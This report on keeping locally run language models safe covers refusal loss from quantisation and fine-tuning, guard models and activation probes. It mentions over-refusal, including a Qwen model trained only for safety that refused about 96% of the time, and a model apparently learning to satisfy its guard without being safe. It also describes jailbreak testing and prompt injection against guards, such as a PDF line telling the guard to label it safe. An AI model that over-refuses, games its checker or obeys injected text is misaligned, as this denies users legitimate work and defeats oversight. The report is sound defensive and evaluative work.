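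*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and storage format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of them, text quality stayed roughly the same or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a compressed 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model. An office that checked only text quality would have approved this copy, because it scored 8 points higher than the original on a common measure of quality.

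Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found much smaller changes in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*. They tested eight models with under 2 billion parameters. After correcting their figures with human judgements, they found that storing the weights in 4 bits raised compliance with harmful requests by 2.6 points overall. The changes varied widely between models, and one refused 18.5 points less often.

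Kaya compared 4-bit copies of three models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, with the originals and found that the effect on safety varied by model. The copy of Qwen2.5-3B was more likely than the original to continue a harmful answer that the tester had started. The copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original, but this was no real gain in safety because the copy also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

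The results for the two Llama models show that a format's name is a poor guide to safety. AWQ, GPTQ and NF4 are common methods of 4-bit storage, and MLX is software for running and compressing models. A plus sign means the compressed copy complied more often or refused less often.

| Model | 4-bit method | Source | Type of request | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | NF4 | Abbas and colleagues | Plain | +0.4 |
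| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | Kadadekar | Plain | +61.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | Kadadekar | Plain | +68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | Kadadekar | Plain | +22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | Kaya | Jailbreak | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | Kadadekar | Plain | +20.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | Kaya | Jailbreak | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MLX default | Kaya | Jailbreak | −10.3 |

Some of the disagreement must come from the different requests and scoring methods, but Kaya's control experiments suggest that the particular file matters too. Adding random errors to the weights, as large as the real rounding errors, hardly changed compliance on average. Doubling the real errors increased the change in behaviour, and reversing them tended to reverse it. Neither the number of bits nor the loss of general ability predicted the change. The effect therefore seems to depend on the exact pattern of rounding, which can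 differ between two files with the same label.

Operators with enough memory should choose 8 bits. Kaya and Kadadekar found little or no change at 8 bits, and Abbas and colleagues found a significant change in only one of their eight models, which refused more often. Among the GGUF formats, which are widely used for local models, Kadadekar found that those with 5 bits or more changed refusals by less than 3 points. AWQ and GPTQ did worst, with large hidden losses in seven of eleven copies.

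Researchers have also proposed compression methods designed to preserve refusals, and patches to restore them afterwards. Kaya cites a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues on one of these approaches, quantisation-aware safety patching. Kadadekar mentions several but tests none, and warns that a repaired model needs the same direct safety tests as any other. For most operators, trying another format takes less work than repairing an unsafe copy.

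### How harmless training data can weaken a model

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful, so screening the data for harmful content doesn't prevent this. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) describes two models with 7 billion parameters that became easier to attack after training on school mathematics, on judging the sentiment of sentences, or on code. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites evidence that just 100 harmless examples can do severe damage. Formatting may also matter. One of the studies reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical notation tended to do the most harm.

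In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why further training on harmless data can make a model less safe. When a training example answers a request that the original model would have refused, the model learns to answer instead of refusing. Even if that request is harmless, the model can then start answering harmful ones too. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they found that training on ordinary harmless data reduced safety modestly, while training on harmless requests that the model had initially tended to refuse reduced it much more.

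Some offices may not realise that their training data contains many requests the original model would refuse. A poison information centre's files are full of questions about toxic doses, and a migration office's files describe torture and trafficking. Before training, an operator can give the original model a sample of its own requests and count the refusals. If the count is high, training on the matching answers could also weaken refusals that the office wants to keep.

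The worst published results come from fine-tuning on data that researchers selected to weaken safety. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that training speech models on harmless recordings chosen with a similarity filter raised the success rate of jailbreaks from less than 10% to as much as 87.12%. An office that trains a model to transcribe its meetings would probably see a much smaller effect, but it would have to measure the effect to know its size.

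The simplest repair is to mix safety examples, meaning harmful requests paired with refusals, into the operator's own training data. This is easier if the developer has published the examples used for the original model. If the operator adds too many, the model will start refusing legitimate work. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the problem as a kind of forgetting and adapts methods from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without losing old abilities. Adding more ordinary data is a weaker remedy. Wang and colleagues found that it only partly offset the damage.

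The only published gain for Ticino's fine-tuned translator is in translation quality, and Kadadekar's results show that a gain in quality is no evidence that a model still refuses what it refused before fine-tuning. A translator may need to refuse few requests, but the canton should still test which ones the model refuses before anyone reuses it for a chat assistant.

### Testing before and after every change

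The safest policy is to compare every new version with the one it came from. An operator would test the original model, fine-tune it and test it again, then compress it and test it a third time. If refusals drop, the operator knows which step to redo. If the original is too large for the operator's own graphics card, the operator can run the first test on rented hardware, since public test prompts contain no confidential data.

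Each test should include:

- plain harmful requests and known jailbreaks
- harmless requests that sound dangerous, to catch a model that refuses too much
- documents with hidden instructions, if the model will read documents from outside
- all the languages in which people will use the model

Safety tests should use the same reasoning mode and standing instructions that the model has in daily use. Quality tests should run alongside them, and neither kind of test can replace the other.

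Even a harmless change to a model alters some answers, so the important question is whether the changes lean in one direction. In Kaya's main test, 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts, although the overall rate of harmful answers hardly moved. When Kaya compressed Llama 3.2 3B to 4 bits, the original answered 54 prompts that the compressed copy did not, and the compressed copy answered 13 that the original did not. If compression had no real effect, those two numbers should have been about equal.

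The scoring method can also mislead. Abbas and colleagues first used a list of refusal phrases, which missed two-thirds of the refusals in a sample that deliberately included known problem cases. One family of models wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe that the list didn't contain. Another AI model can do the scoring, but the one Kaya used rated 21.1% of one model's answers harmful, while his own labelling put the rate at 38.3%. So a person should read at least some of the answers, starting with those where the old and new versions disagree.

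The same comparison is worth repeating when the operator installs a new release, changes the standing instructions or updates the software that runs the model. The operator should keep the old model file until the new one has passed, in case staff need to go back to it.

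## Guard models that check requests and answers

A small model fails to refuse many harmful requests, so an operator needs another way to catch them. This is usually a guard model, which is often smaller than the main model.

### From a text to a verdict

When an employee sends a request, the software around the main model first passes it to the guard, together with a description of what counts as unsafe. The guard returns either a label or a score, which the software compares with a threshold. The software then blocks the request, raises an alarm or lets it through. The guard also checks the main model's answer. The software sends the request again with the answer, because "about twenty grams" is harmless in reply to a question about yeast but not to one about poison.

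Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, describe how their guard computes its score. The guard is a language model that must begin its reply with "safe" or "unsafe". It gives each word a raw score $z$, and a standard formula turns the two scores into a probability:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

If a guard model gives a text raw scores of 1.0 for "unsafe" and 1.5 for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is about 0.38. A threshold of 0.5 lets the text through, and a threshold of 0.3 blocks it.

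That 0.38 doesn't mean that 38% of such texts are harmful, so the operator has to try several thresholds on its own requests to find a suitable one. The names of the settings can also mislead, and an administrator who picks "high" to be strict could get the most lenient setting. Wang and Li write that high sensitivity means acting on weaker signs of harm, but the threshold they call "high", 0.7, blocks the fewest texts.

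Other guard models output a label in words. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe. Operators can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained some models to flag texts readily and others to flag them sparingly, then labeled a text controversial when the models disagreed.

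### Fixed categories or the operator's own policy

Most guards, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard, come with a fixed list of harms. Qwen3Guard's list has nine entries, including violence, self-harm, personal data, copyright and "politically sensitive topics". The operator can ignore alarms in a category it doesn't care about, but adding a category generally requires retraining the guard.

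OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy written by the operator. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier learns a policy only indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's model receives the policy together with the text to be checked, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A poison information centre could write a policy that allows questions about lethal doses but flags requests for help in hiding a poisoning. If the wording worked badly, the centre could change it the same day.

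OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by having it apply several policies at once, and it scored a point only if every label was right. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports 43.6% for the 20-billion-parameter version, about the same as GPT-5's reasoning mode (43.2%) and well above the ordinary gpt-oss-20b (32.1%). OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that writing out the reasoning takes time and computing power. The reasoning can also include invented rules that are not in the policy, so it isn't a reliable explanation of the verdict.

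*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) found that guard models that reason before answering did 3–4% better on custom policies than those that don't. It suggests turning reasoning off for categories the guard learned in training, which would remove most of the delay in routine use.

### Whole answers, streams and hardware

A whole-answer guard starts only after the main model has finished, so either the user waits for both models or the text appears on screen unchecked. A streaming guard checks each token as the main model produces it and can stop an answer partway through.

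Qwen3Guard comes in streaming and non-streaming versions, and the streaming version scores about two points lower out of 100. It raises an alarm only when two tokens in a row look unsafe, so that a single odd word doesn't trigger it. The Qwen Team had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers, and the guard's first alarm fell in that sentence in nearly 86% of them. It did less well on the written reasoning of reasoning models, where it caught the problem within the first 128 tokens in about two-thirds of cases.

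An operator could instead run a whole-answer guard repeatedly on the growing text, but this takes a lot of compute. If the guard rereads everything after each 32 tokens, an answer of 1,024 tokens takes 32 checks and almost 17,000 tokens of reading. *SentGuard* (2026) compromises by checking after each sentence. Streaming matters less for Ticino's translator than for a chat assistant, because a clerk has little use for part of a letter and would lose little by waiting for the whole answer.

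The table gives the memory each guard's weights need at 16 bits per parameter, the usual unquantised format. Bielik Guard is a Polish guard that classifies text but does not generate it.

| Guard | Parameters (billions) | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard | 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.25 or 0.9 GB |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4 or 8 | 1.2, 8 or 16 GB |
| Granite Guardian | 2 or 8 | 4 or 16 GB |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 16 GB |
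| ShieldGemma | 9 or 27 | 18 or 54 GB |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20 | fits a 16 GB card, already compressed |

The last figure comes from the model card, as quoted by TechInformed. On an 80-gigabyte graphics card, a main model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 gigabytes. The largest Qwen3Guard would take 16 of the remaining 26, leaving 10 for the text of all users' conversations. The smallest would leave almost 25. The smallest version scores only two points lower than the largest on English answers, so an English-speaking office could reasonably choose it.

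Few published figures show how much delay guard models add. Wang and Li report that 95% of their guard's checks finish within 275 milliseconds, so checking both the request and the answer would usually add about half a second or less. Their guard is a 14-billion-parameter model quantised to need 4.2 times less memory, or roughly 7 gigabytes instead of 28. They describe it as compressed "to 3.3B", but quantisation doesn't remove parameters. Guards that reason need more computing power. OpenAI says that safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing power in some of its recent launches.

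### How standalone guards compare

The *SingProbe Technical Report*, published in August 2026 by the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, contains the broadest recent comparison. It uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of harmful items that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are right. The averages below cover six public benchmarks for requests and eight for answers. YuFeng-XGuard is another open guard.

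| Guard | F1 on requests | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict | 0.842 | 0.860 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, loose | 0.809 | 0.849 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 0.871 | 0.851 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6B | 0.846 | 0.850 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.868 | 0.780 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.799 | 0.770 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 0.712 | 0.657 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.734 | 0.609 |

Several guard models small enough to fit easily alongside a main model beat GPT-5.1 at checking answers, including one with only 0.6 billion parameters, though GPT-5.1 did better than Qwen3Guard at checking requests. This kind of classification may therefore not need a frontier model, which is good news for sites that can't call one.

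An operator can't tell from the table which guard to install. Ant Group ran the test to present a competing tool, a probe that scored slightly higher on answers, and it took some of the other guards' scores from its own earlier report. One of the benchmarks comes from the team that made YuFeng-XGuard. The benchmarks are public, and guards may have been trained on data from the same collections. GPT-5.1 had no such tuning and was no longer OpenAI's newest model.

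The benchmarks also use different definitions of harm. In the Qwen Team's own tests of English requests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 0.914 in strict mode and 0.760 in loose mode on the Aegis benchmark. On ToxicChat it did better in loose mode, scoring 0.828 compared with 0.689 in strict mode. A low score for GPT-5.1 may therefore partly reflect a different definition of harm. Qwen3Guard's headline average of 0.900 uses the better mode for each benchmark, but an operator has to pick one mode, and either one averages about 0.86.

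### Why most alarms can be false

A guard model's flags are much more likely to be false alarms in an ordinary office than on a benchmark, because almost no office requests are harmful. If employees send 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, a guard that catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 90 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones.

| | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate |
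|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 999 | about 100 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8% | 47% |

At the 1% false positive rate, whoever reads the alarms will find eleven harmless requests for each harmful one, and will probably stop reading carefully. If the software blocks requests instead of raising alarms, it will stop 999 legitimate ones. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise the share of correct alarms only from 8% to 9%, so most offices would gain more from a lower false positive rate than from a higher catch rate.

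F1 scores from balanced benchmarks hide this problem. The guard with the 1% rate would score 0.94 on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The same guard would score 0.15 in the office, where harmful items are much rarer.

Some guards can keep false alarms below 0.1%, at least on easy material. Ant Group tested guards on five sets of harmless tasks, and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B wrongly flagged 0.02% of requests and 0.06% of answers in loose mode, and 0.16% and 0.27% in strict mode. But three of the five sets consist of mathematics and programming exercises, on which it raised no false alarms. On a set of general instructions, which is closer to office work, strict mode flagged 0.50% of requests and 0.74% of answers. The rates would probably be higher in a migration office whose files describe torture.

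*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) provides rare figures from real traffic. On prompts that people had sent to Polish language models, the paper's smaller guard had a false positive rate of 0.63%, and 78% of its alarms were correct. HerBERT-PL-Guard, an older Polish guard of the same size, had a false positive rate of 4.70%, and only 32% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that at least 2% of the prompts were harmful, about twenty times the share in the example above. In an office where one request in a thousand is harmful, only about one in eight of the new guard's alarms would be correct, even if it caught 90% of the harmful requests.

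The first version of the same project's guard flagged too many harmless prompts about crime, so the developers changed the threshold for that category without retraining the guard. This cut the false positive rate on real prompts from 1.20% to 0.63%, but on a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, almost all about crime, the share that the guard caught fell from 70% to 56%. An operator can run a guard silently on a few weeks of ordinary requests to see how many alarms each threshold produces before letting it block anything.

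### What "119 languages" means

Language support varies more than the developers' claims suggest. *TWGuard* (2026) notes that ShieldGemma was trained mainly in English and that Llama Guard supports eight languages. Developers claim support for 119 languages for both Qwen3Guard and OpenGuardrails.

Qwen3Guard's claim to work in many languages rests mostly on Qwen3, the underlying language model, which was trained on general text in many languages. For the safety training, the Qwen Team machine-translated examples into 15 more languages. Chinese and English make up almost half of the safety data, and German, French and Italian about 3% each. All languages outside the 13 largest together make up less than 6%. The team tested the guard on requests in 40 languages and on answers in 17.

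In those tests, the guard model also worked in less common languages, but how well depended on its size and mode. On requests in the 30 less common languages, the largest version in strict mode averaged an F1 of 0.839, against 0.921 in English. The smallest version averaged 0.722, so using it to save memory sacrifices more accuracy in Lithuanian or Greek than in English. In loose mode, the largest version did far worse, falling to 0.748 in English and 0.439 in the less common languages. An office that switched to loose mode because of false alarms could lose much of its protection without noticing.

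OpenGuardrails has less published evidence for its claim to support 119 languages. Wang and Li name neither the base model nor the languages, and they publish multilingual results on the same two benchmarks that the Qwen Team used. Together these cover at most 57 languages, so more than half of the 119 have no published test. The scores are also puzzling. The guard averages 0.973 on requests, with 0.990 in Arabic but 0.905 in English, although guards normally do best in English. The paper also lists Qwen3Guard-8B's loose mode at 0.916 in English, whereas the Qwen Team reports 0.748. Some overlap between training and test data would explain the high scores, but there may be other explanations. Wang and Li say that different countries need local fine-tuning, which their company sells.

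*CREST* (2025) is more open about how such claims work. It aims to cover 100 languages but trains on only 13, each chosen to represent a group of related languages. This can be a sensible way to save effort if someone also tests the model on the other 87.

### Tests by native speakers

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open systems in eleven languages, including two current multilingual guards. They used hate-speech tests in which a harmful text and a harmless one may contain the same slur or swear word, so that a system can't succeed by spotting words. They compared each system's ability to rank harmful texts above harmless ones with the judgements of individual native speakers. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse. More capable systems did better in nine languages, but performance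 in Arabic and Hindi written in Latin letters stayed near chance.

Two of the three authors work at the company Tuteliq. The remedy they favour, recognising what a message does instead of how it looks, is still untested. Hate speech is only one of the things an office guard model has to catch. But the comparison slightly favoured the systems, because it scored them on their whole ranking and people on a single yes-or-no decision.

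The study also warns against judging a guard by its false positives alone. A guard that cannot process a language may flag nothing in it, which gives a false positive rate of zero and makes the speakers with the least protection appear to be the best treated.

Poor language skills in the main model can also mislead testers. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that models answering in African languages often failed to help with harmful requests only because their replies were garbled or incomplete. A tester who counts these replies as refusals will overestimate the model's safety, and the apparent refusals may disappear as the model's language skills improve.

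A small country can build a guard for one language. For Bielik Guard, more than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 Polish texts, and training took about two hours on one data-centre graphics card. Such a guard still needs testing on untidy writing. When Wróbel and colleagues altered the accents, spacing and letters in the test texts, the smaller Bielik guard caught 62% of harmful content, down from 81%. Many people leave out accents when they type quickly, so an office would see some of this every day. *TWGuard* fine-tuned an existing guard on local examples, including Taiwanese political terms, internet slang and sentences that mix Hokkien with Mandarin. This takes much less data than training a general multilingual guard. *AfriGuard* trained small guards with 270 million parameters, which were still weaker in African languages than in English.

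### Local law and specialist fields

Administrative law is full of rules with exceptions and conditions, such as "do not give out a person's address, except to a court, and then only on written request". A guard that reads the operator's policy seems to be the right tool for applying them. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well guards do this on 1,000 AI-written conversations. Each came with a policy in three versions: independent rules, the same rules with exceptions and conditions, and a version that used invented concepts that no model could know from training. To score a point, a guard had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke.

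| | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, one rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |

The scoring is strict, because each conversation broke about six rules on average and a single mistake meant no credit for that conversation. An office that only needs to decide whether to block an answer would see better results. But the fall from 36.8% to 2.3% shows that an office can't simply give this guard a chapter of benefits law as its policy.

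Checking one rule at a time recovers most of the loss, but someone must first work out which exceptions belong to which rule. Policies with exceptions average 29 rules, so a typical one would take 29 checks. When the rules were independent, models often matched a keyword and missed that the speaker was quoting or denying it. When rules had exceptions, models often applied an exception because a single phrase resembled it. These errors suggest that short policies with few exceptions are safer for a small guard.

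A guard with fixed categories applies its developer's norms. On Alibaba's in-house test of politically sensitive requests in Chinese, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 0.886 in strict mode and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.198. The Qwen Team defines the category as deliberate and demonstrable falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. Before blocking anything in this category, a European office should test whether the guard would also flag a citizen's angry but truthful complaint about a ministry.

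The ranking of guards changes in specialist fields. Ant Group's comparison includes ExpGuardTest, a benchmark of specialist requests and answers. Granite Guardian was weak in the general table but did best on ExpGuardTest's requests, scoring 0.912, ahead of GPT-5.1 (0.855), Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode (0.830), Llama Guard 3 (0.708) and ShieldGemma (0.534). A hospital that chose by the overall average would have ruled out the guard that did best on requests like its own. Granite Guardian can also check whether an answer follows from the documents the model retrieved, which most guards don't do.

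### Guards from the same family as the model

An office that runs a Qwen model may choose Qwen3Guard to go with it. The guard is built on Qwen3, and older Qwen models wrote many of its unsafe examples. Several Qwen models voted on the labels for the unlabelled data, and another then corrected the labels. Alibaba's translation model translated the data into other languages. If all of these models fail to recognise a slang term for a drug, the main model may answer a question about it and the guard may label the answer safe.

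The number of harmful answers that get through depends on how often the main model and the guard fail on the same requests. Suppose the main model complies with 30 of 100 harmful requests and the guard misses 10 of the 100. If the failures are unrelated, about 3 harmful answers get through. If the guard misses only requests that the main model complies with, all 10 get through. None of the published comparisons measures this overlap for a particular pair of models.

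The risk is greatest when the developer has used the guard to train the main model. The Qwen Team did this with a version of Qwen3-4B, rewarding it for answers that Qwen3Guard called safe. When safety was the only reward, the model learned to refuse about 96% of the time. The team then added a reward for being helpful. For the final measurements it replaced Qwen3Guard with two other judges, because the model might have learned to satisfy the guard without being safe. An operator who used Qwen3Guard to check that model would have the same problem. The two judges also disagreed about answers written without reasoning, with one rating 98.1% of them safe and the other 86.5%.

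Guards that are language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could override the standing instructions, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the ordinary gpt-oss-20b. The test used a chat setting, which the guard isn't meant for, so the rate in normal use may differ. Before any guard goes into service, it is still worth testing it on a PDF containing a line that tells the reader to classify the document as safe.

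A guard from a different developer than the main model probably shares fewer of its blind spots, but this isn't guaranteed. HerBERT-PL-Guard, for instance, was trained partly on Polish translations of data used for two other guards. An operator can measure the overlap by collecting the harmful requests that the main model answered in testing and running the guard on them. If the guard misses 10% of harmful requests in general but 30% of these, it shares blind spots with the main model, and the operator should try another guard.

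## Reading warning signs from the model's internal activations

A guard model processes the whole conversation again after the main model has processed it. An operator that has the main model's weights can avoid this second pass by checking that model's internal activations for warning signs.

### What a probe reads

A language model is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For each token, every layer takes a list of several thousand numbers from the layer below, transforms it and passes it up. The last list determines the next token. These numbers, called activations, can hold information that never appears in the reply, such as how closely a request resembles known requests about weapons. They stay on the graphics card only briefly, but the operator's software can copy them while the model runs. Customers who use a model through a provider receive only text, so they can't copy the activations.

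The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that such a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, even if it reads every layer. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion calculations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

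### From Anthropic's probe to an open one

Cunningham and colleagues built their probe at Anthropic to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It scores every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate guard model. The system then combines the probe's score with the guard model's. In a month-long silent trial on real traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of requests. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

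Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a separate guard's scores than two separate guards' scores agreed with each other, although all were trained on the same kind of data. An operator that already runs one guard may therefore gain more from adding a probe than a second guard, which may share more of the first one's blind spots. The evidence covers only weapons, though, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate guards did.

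Alibaba has a similar tool called Kelp. *NExT-Guard* (2026) says that Kelp detects risk token by token and can interrupt an answer. Operators can't use Anthropic's probe directly because it works only with Claude. Ant Group released SingProbe to fill this gap, with ready-made probes for 29 open models, 19 of which have 35 billion parameters or fewer.

### How SingProbe learns where an answer goes wrong

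SingProbe reads three layers, one near the bottom of the stack, one in the middle and one near the top. It passes their activations to a small attention block, which lets the score at one token take earlier tokens into account:

$$s_t = g\left(h_t^{\text{bottom}},\, h_t^{\text{middle}},\, h_t^{\text{top}}\right)$$

The output $s_t$ consists of ten scores. Seven are for kinds of harmful intent in the request, such as crime or hacking, and an eighth is for "safe" requests. Another score estimates whether the answer so far is unsafe, and the last estimates whether it contains a hallucination, meaning a false or unsupported statement. The probe for Qwen3.8 27B has 10 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the smallest Qwen3Guard model.

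To train token scores directly, someone would have to mark the exact point at which each answer becomes harmful, which is slow and often a matter of opinion. Labels for whole answers are much easier to get. But if the training simply gave every token the label of the whole answer, a harmful answer that began with a harmless paragraph about kitchen chemistry would teach the probe that kitchen chemistry is harmful. SingProbe avoids most of this by weighting the tokens unequally:

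$$\text{loss} = \sum_t \alpha_t \, \ell_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\beta p_t / T}}{\sum_k e^{\beta p_k / T}}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the probe's error at token $t$, measured against the label of the whole answer, and $p_t$ is the risk the probe currently assigns to that token. $T$ controls how sharply the weights differ. Suppose the probe assigns risks of 0.1 and 0.9 to the two tokens of a harmful answer. With $T = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$, the second token gets 98% of the weight, so the harmful label hardly affects what the probe learns from the harmless first token. In a harmless answer, the highest scores are false alarms, and the same formula makes training correct them most strongly.

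This weighting could go wrong at the start of training, when the probe's scores are still random. The factor $\beta$ prevents that by staying near 0, which weights all tokens equally, until the scores have spread out, and then rising to 1. Anthropic's method uses a similar weighting without this factor.

### How well it detects harmful answers

On Ling-3.0-flash, Ant Group's own model with 124 billion parameters, SingProbe averaged an F1 score of 0.873 on answers, compared with 0.860 for the best standalone guard. It scored 0.867 on requests, slightly below the best guard. In the request test, the probe classified each request by averaging its scores over a reply of up to 512 tokens, so a guard that checks requests before the model replies is still useful.

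Ant Group uses the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a probe finds the harmful part of an answer. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful token scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. SingProbe averaged 0.948 over three benchmarks, and the best streaming guard averaged 0.899.

That lead comes entirely from two benchmarks that Ant Group built itself. SingProbe and one of the Qwen3Guard streaming models both score 0.955 on the third, FineHarm. Ant Group argues that FineHarm's labels are unreliable and that most harmful answers in the older datasets are harmful from the start, which makes the harmful part easy to find. Its own benchmarks include long harmless openings and refusals of harmful requests. This is a reasonable argument for building a new test, but someone outside Ant Group should repeat the comparison.

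Ant Group also trained three other probes on the same model and data. A plain probe that weighted all tokens equally scored an F1 of 0.854 on answers, a reconstruction of Anthropic's method scored 0.865, and a reconstruction of Kelp scored 0.863. SingProbe's weighting raises F1 by about 0.02 over the plain probe, so most of the performance comes from the activations and the training data. SingProbe's token-level AUC is nearly the same as that of Anthropic's method.

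The clearest advantage is low overhead. SingProbe slowed token generation by less than 0.5% with up to 32 requests running at once. Ant Group measured this on the 124-billion-parameter model, and the percentage slowdown could be somewhat higher on a small one.

Most operators will want to know how well the probes work on models they can run. The false alarms in this table come from answers to the general-instruction set in Ant Group's false-alarm test.

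| Main model | F1 on answers | Token-level AUC | False alarms | Hallucination AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.836 | 0.941 | 0.50% | 0.759 |
| Ling-3.0-tiny, 7.9B | 0.851 | 0.948 | 0.14% | 0.777 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.864 | 0.934 | 0.11% | 0.758 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.868 | 0.931 | 0.06% | 0.804 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.866 | 0.918 | 0.05% | 0.805 |
| Ling-3.0-flash, 124B | 0.873 | 0.948 | 0.07% | 0.801 |

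The probes for models of about 30 billion parameters do almost as well as the one for the large model. Their low false alarm rate may matter more to an office than their F1 score. For every 100,000 harmless answers of this kind, the probe for Qwen3.8 27B would raise about 60 false alarms, and the largest Qwen3Guard in strict mode about 740.

These scores are for existing answers that Ant Group fed through the model. Ant Group also ran a live test, in which the main model wrote its own answers, but only on the two Ling models. On the large one, SingProbe did best, with an F1 of 0.645 against 0.596 for the best guard. On the 7.9-billion-parameter one, it came last of four detectors, with 0.473 against 0.585. Harmful answers were rare in this test, which lowers every detector's F1. The correct label for each answer was a majority vote of the other three detectors, so the test measures agreement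 with them. Even so, an operator with a small model shouldn't rely on the figures in the table until it has tried the probe on answers its own model writes.

### Hallucinations

The hallucination score could be the most useful part of SingProbe for a public office, because a guard that looks for harmful content won't detect a wrong income threshold. But it is also the least accurate part. The averages in the table combine six benchmarks with very different results. For Qwen3.8 27B, the AUC is 0.95 on FaithDial (conversations), 0.70 on RAGTruth (answers based on retrieved documents) and 0.62 on FAVA. RAGTruth is the relevant benchmark for a search tool like Liip's, and Gemma 4 31B does better on it, at 0.76.

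In live tests on seven other datasets, where a large Qwen model judged the answers, the probes' average AUC fell to 0.727 for the large Ling model and 0.679 for the small one. Both probes beat four older hallucination probes. On Omniscience, the factual test on which small models do badly, the small Ling model's probe reached only 0.603. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, the large model's probe did slightly worse than guessing.

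At an AUC of 0.727, a threshold that flags one in ten correct answers catches only about a third of the wrong ones, assuming the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width. At an AUC of 0.679, it catches about a quarter under the same assumption. Such scores are good enough for deciding which answers a clerk should check first, but a low score doesn't prove that an answer is right. The developers of Apertus reported an AUC of 0.90 for their own hallucination probe, but on different data, so the two results don't show which probe is better.

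Reading more layers improved SingProbe's detection of hallucinations but hardly changed its detection of harmful answers. Its hallucination AUC was 0.775 with only the top layer, 0.796 with three, and 0.799 with eight.

### Stepping in before a medical error

A probe can sometimes warn of unsafe output before the model produces any. Ant Group recorded the probe's score on 500 answer openings that were still harmless, then had the model continue each one eight times. About 2% of the continuations became unsafe where the score was lowest, compared with 43% where it was highest.

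SingProbe-Med applies this idea to a medical model with 100 billion parameters. Its probe estimates whether the current text contains a medically important statement, whether the answer as a whole is heading towards harm, and whether an error is likely within the next 32 tokens or has just occurred. If the scores are high enough, the software also runs a second version of the model, which Ant Group trained to make mistakes such as wrong doses or drugs unsuitable for the patient. Wherever this version gives a word a higher probability than the normal model does, the software makes that word less likely. After a while, the software goes back to using the normal model alone.

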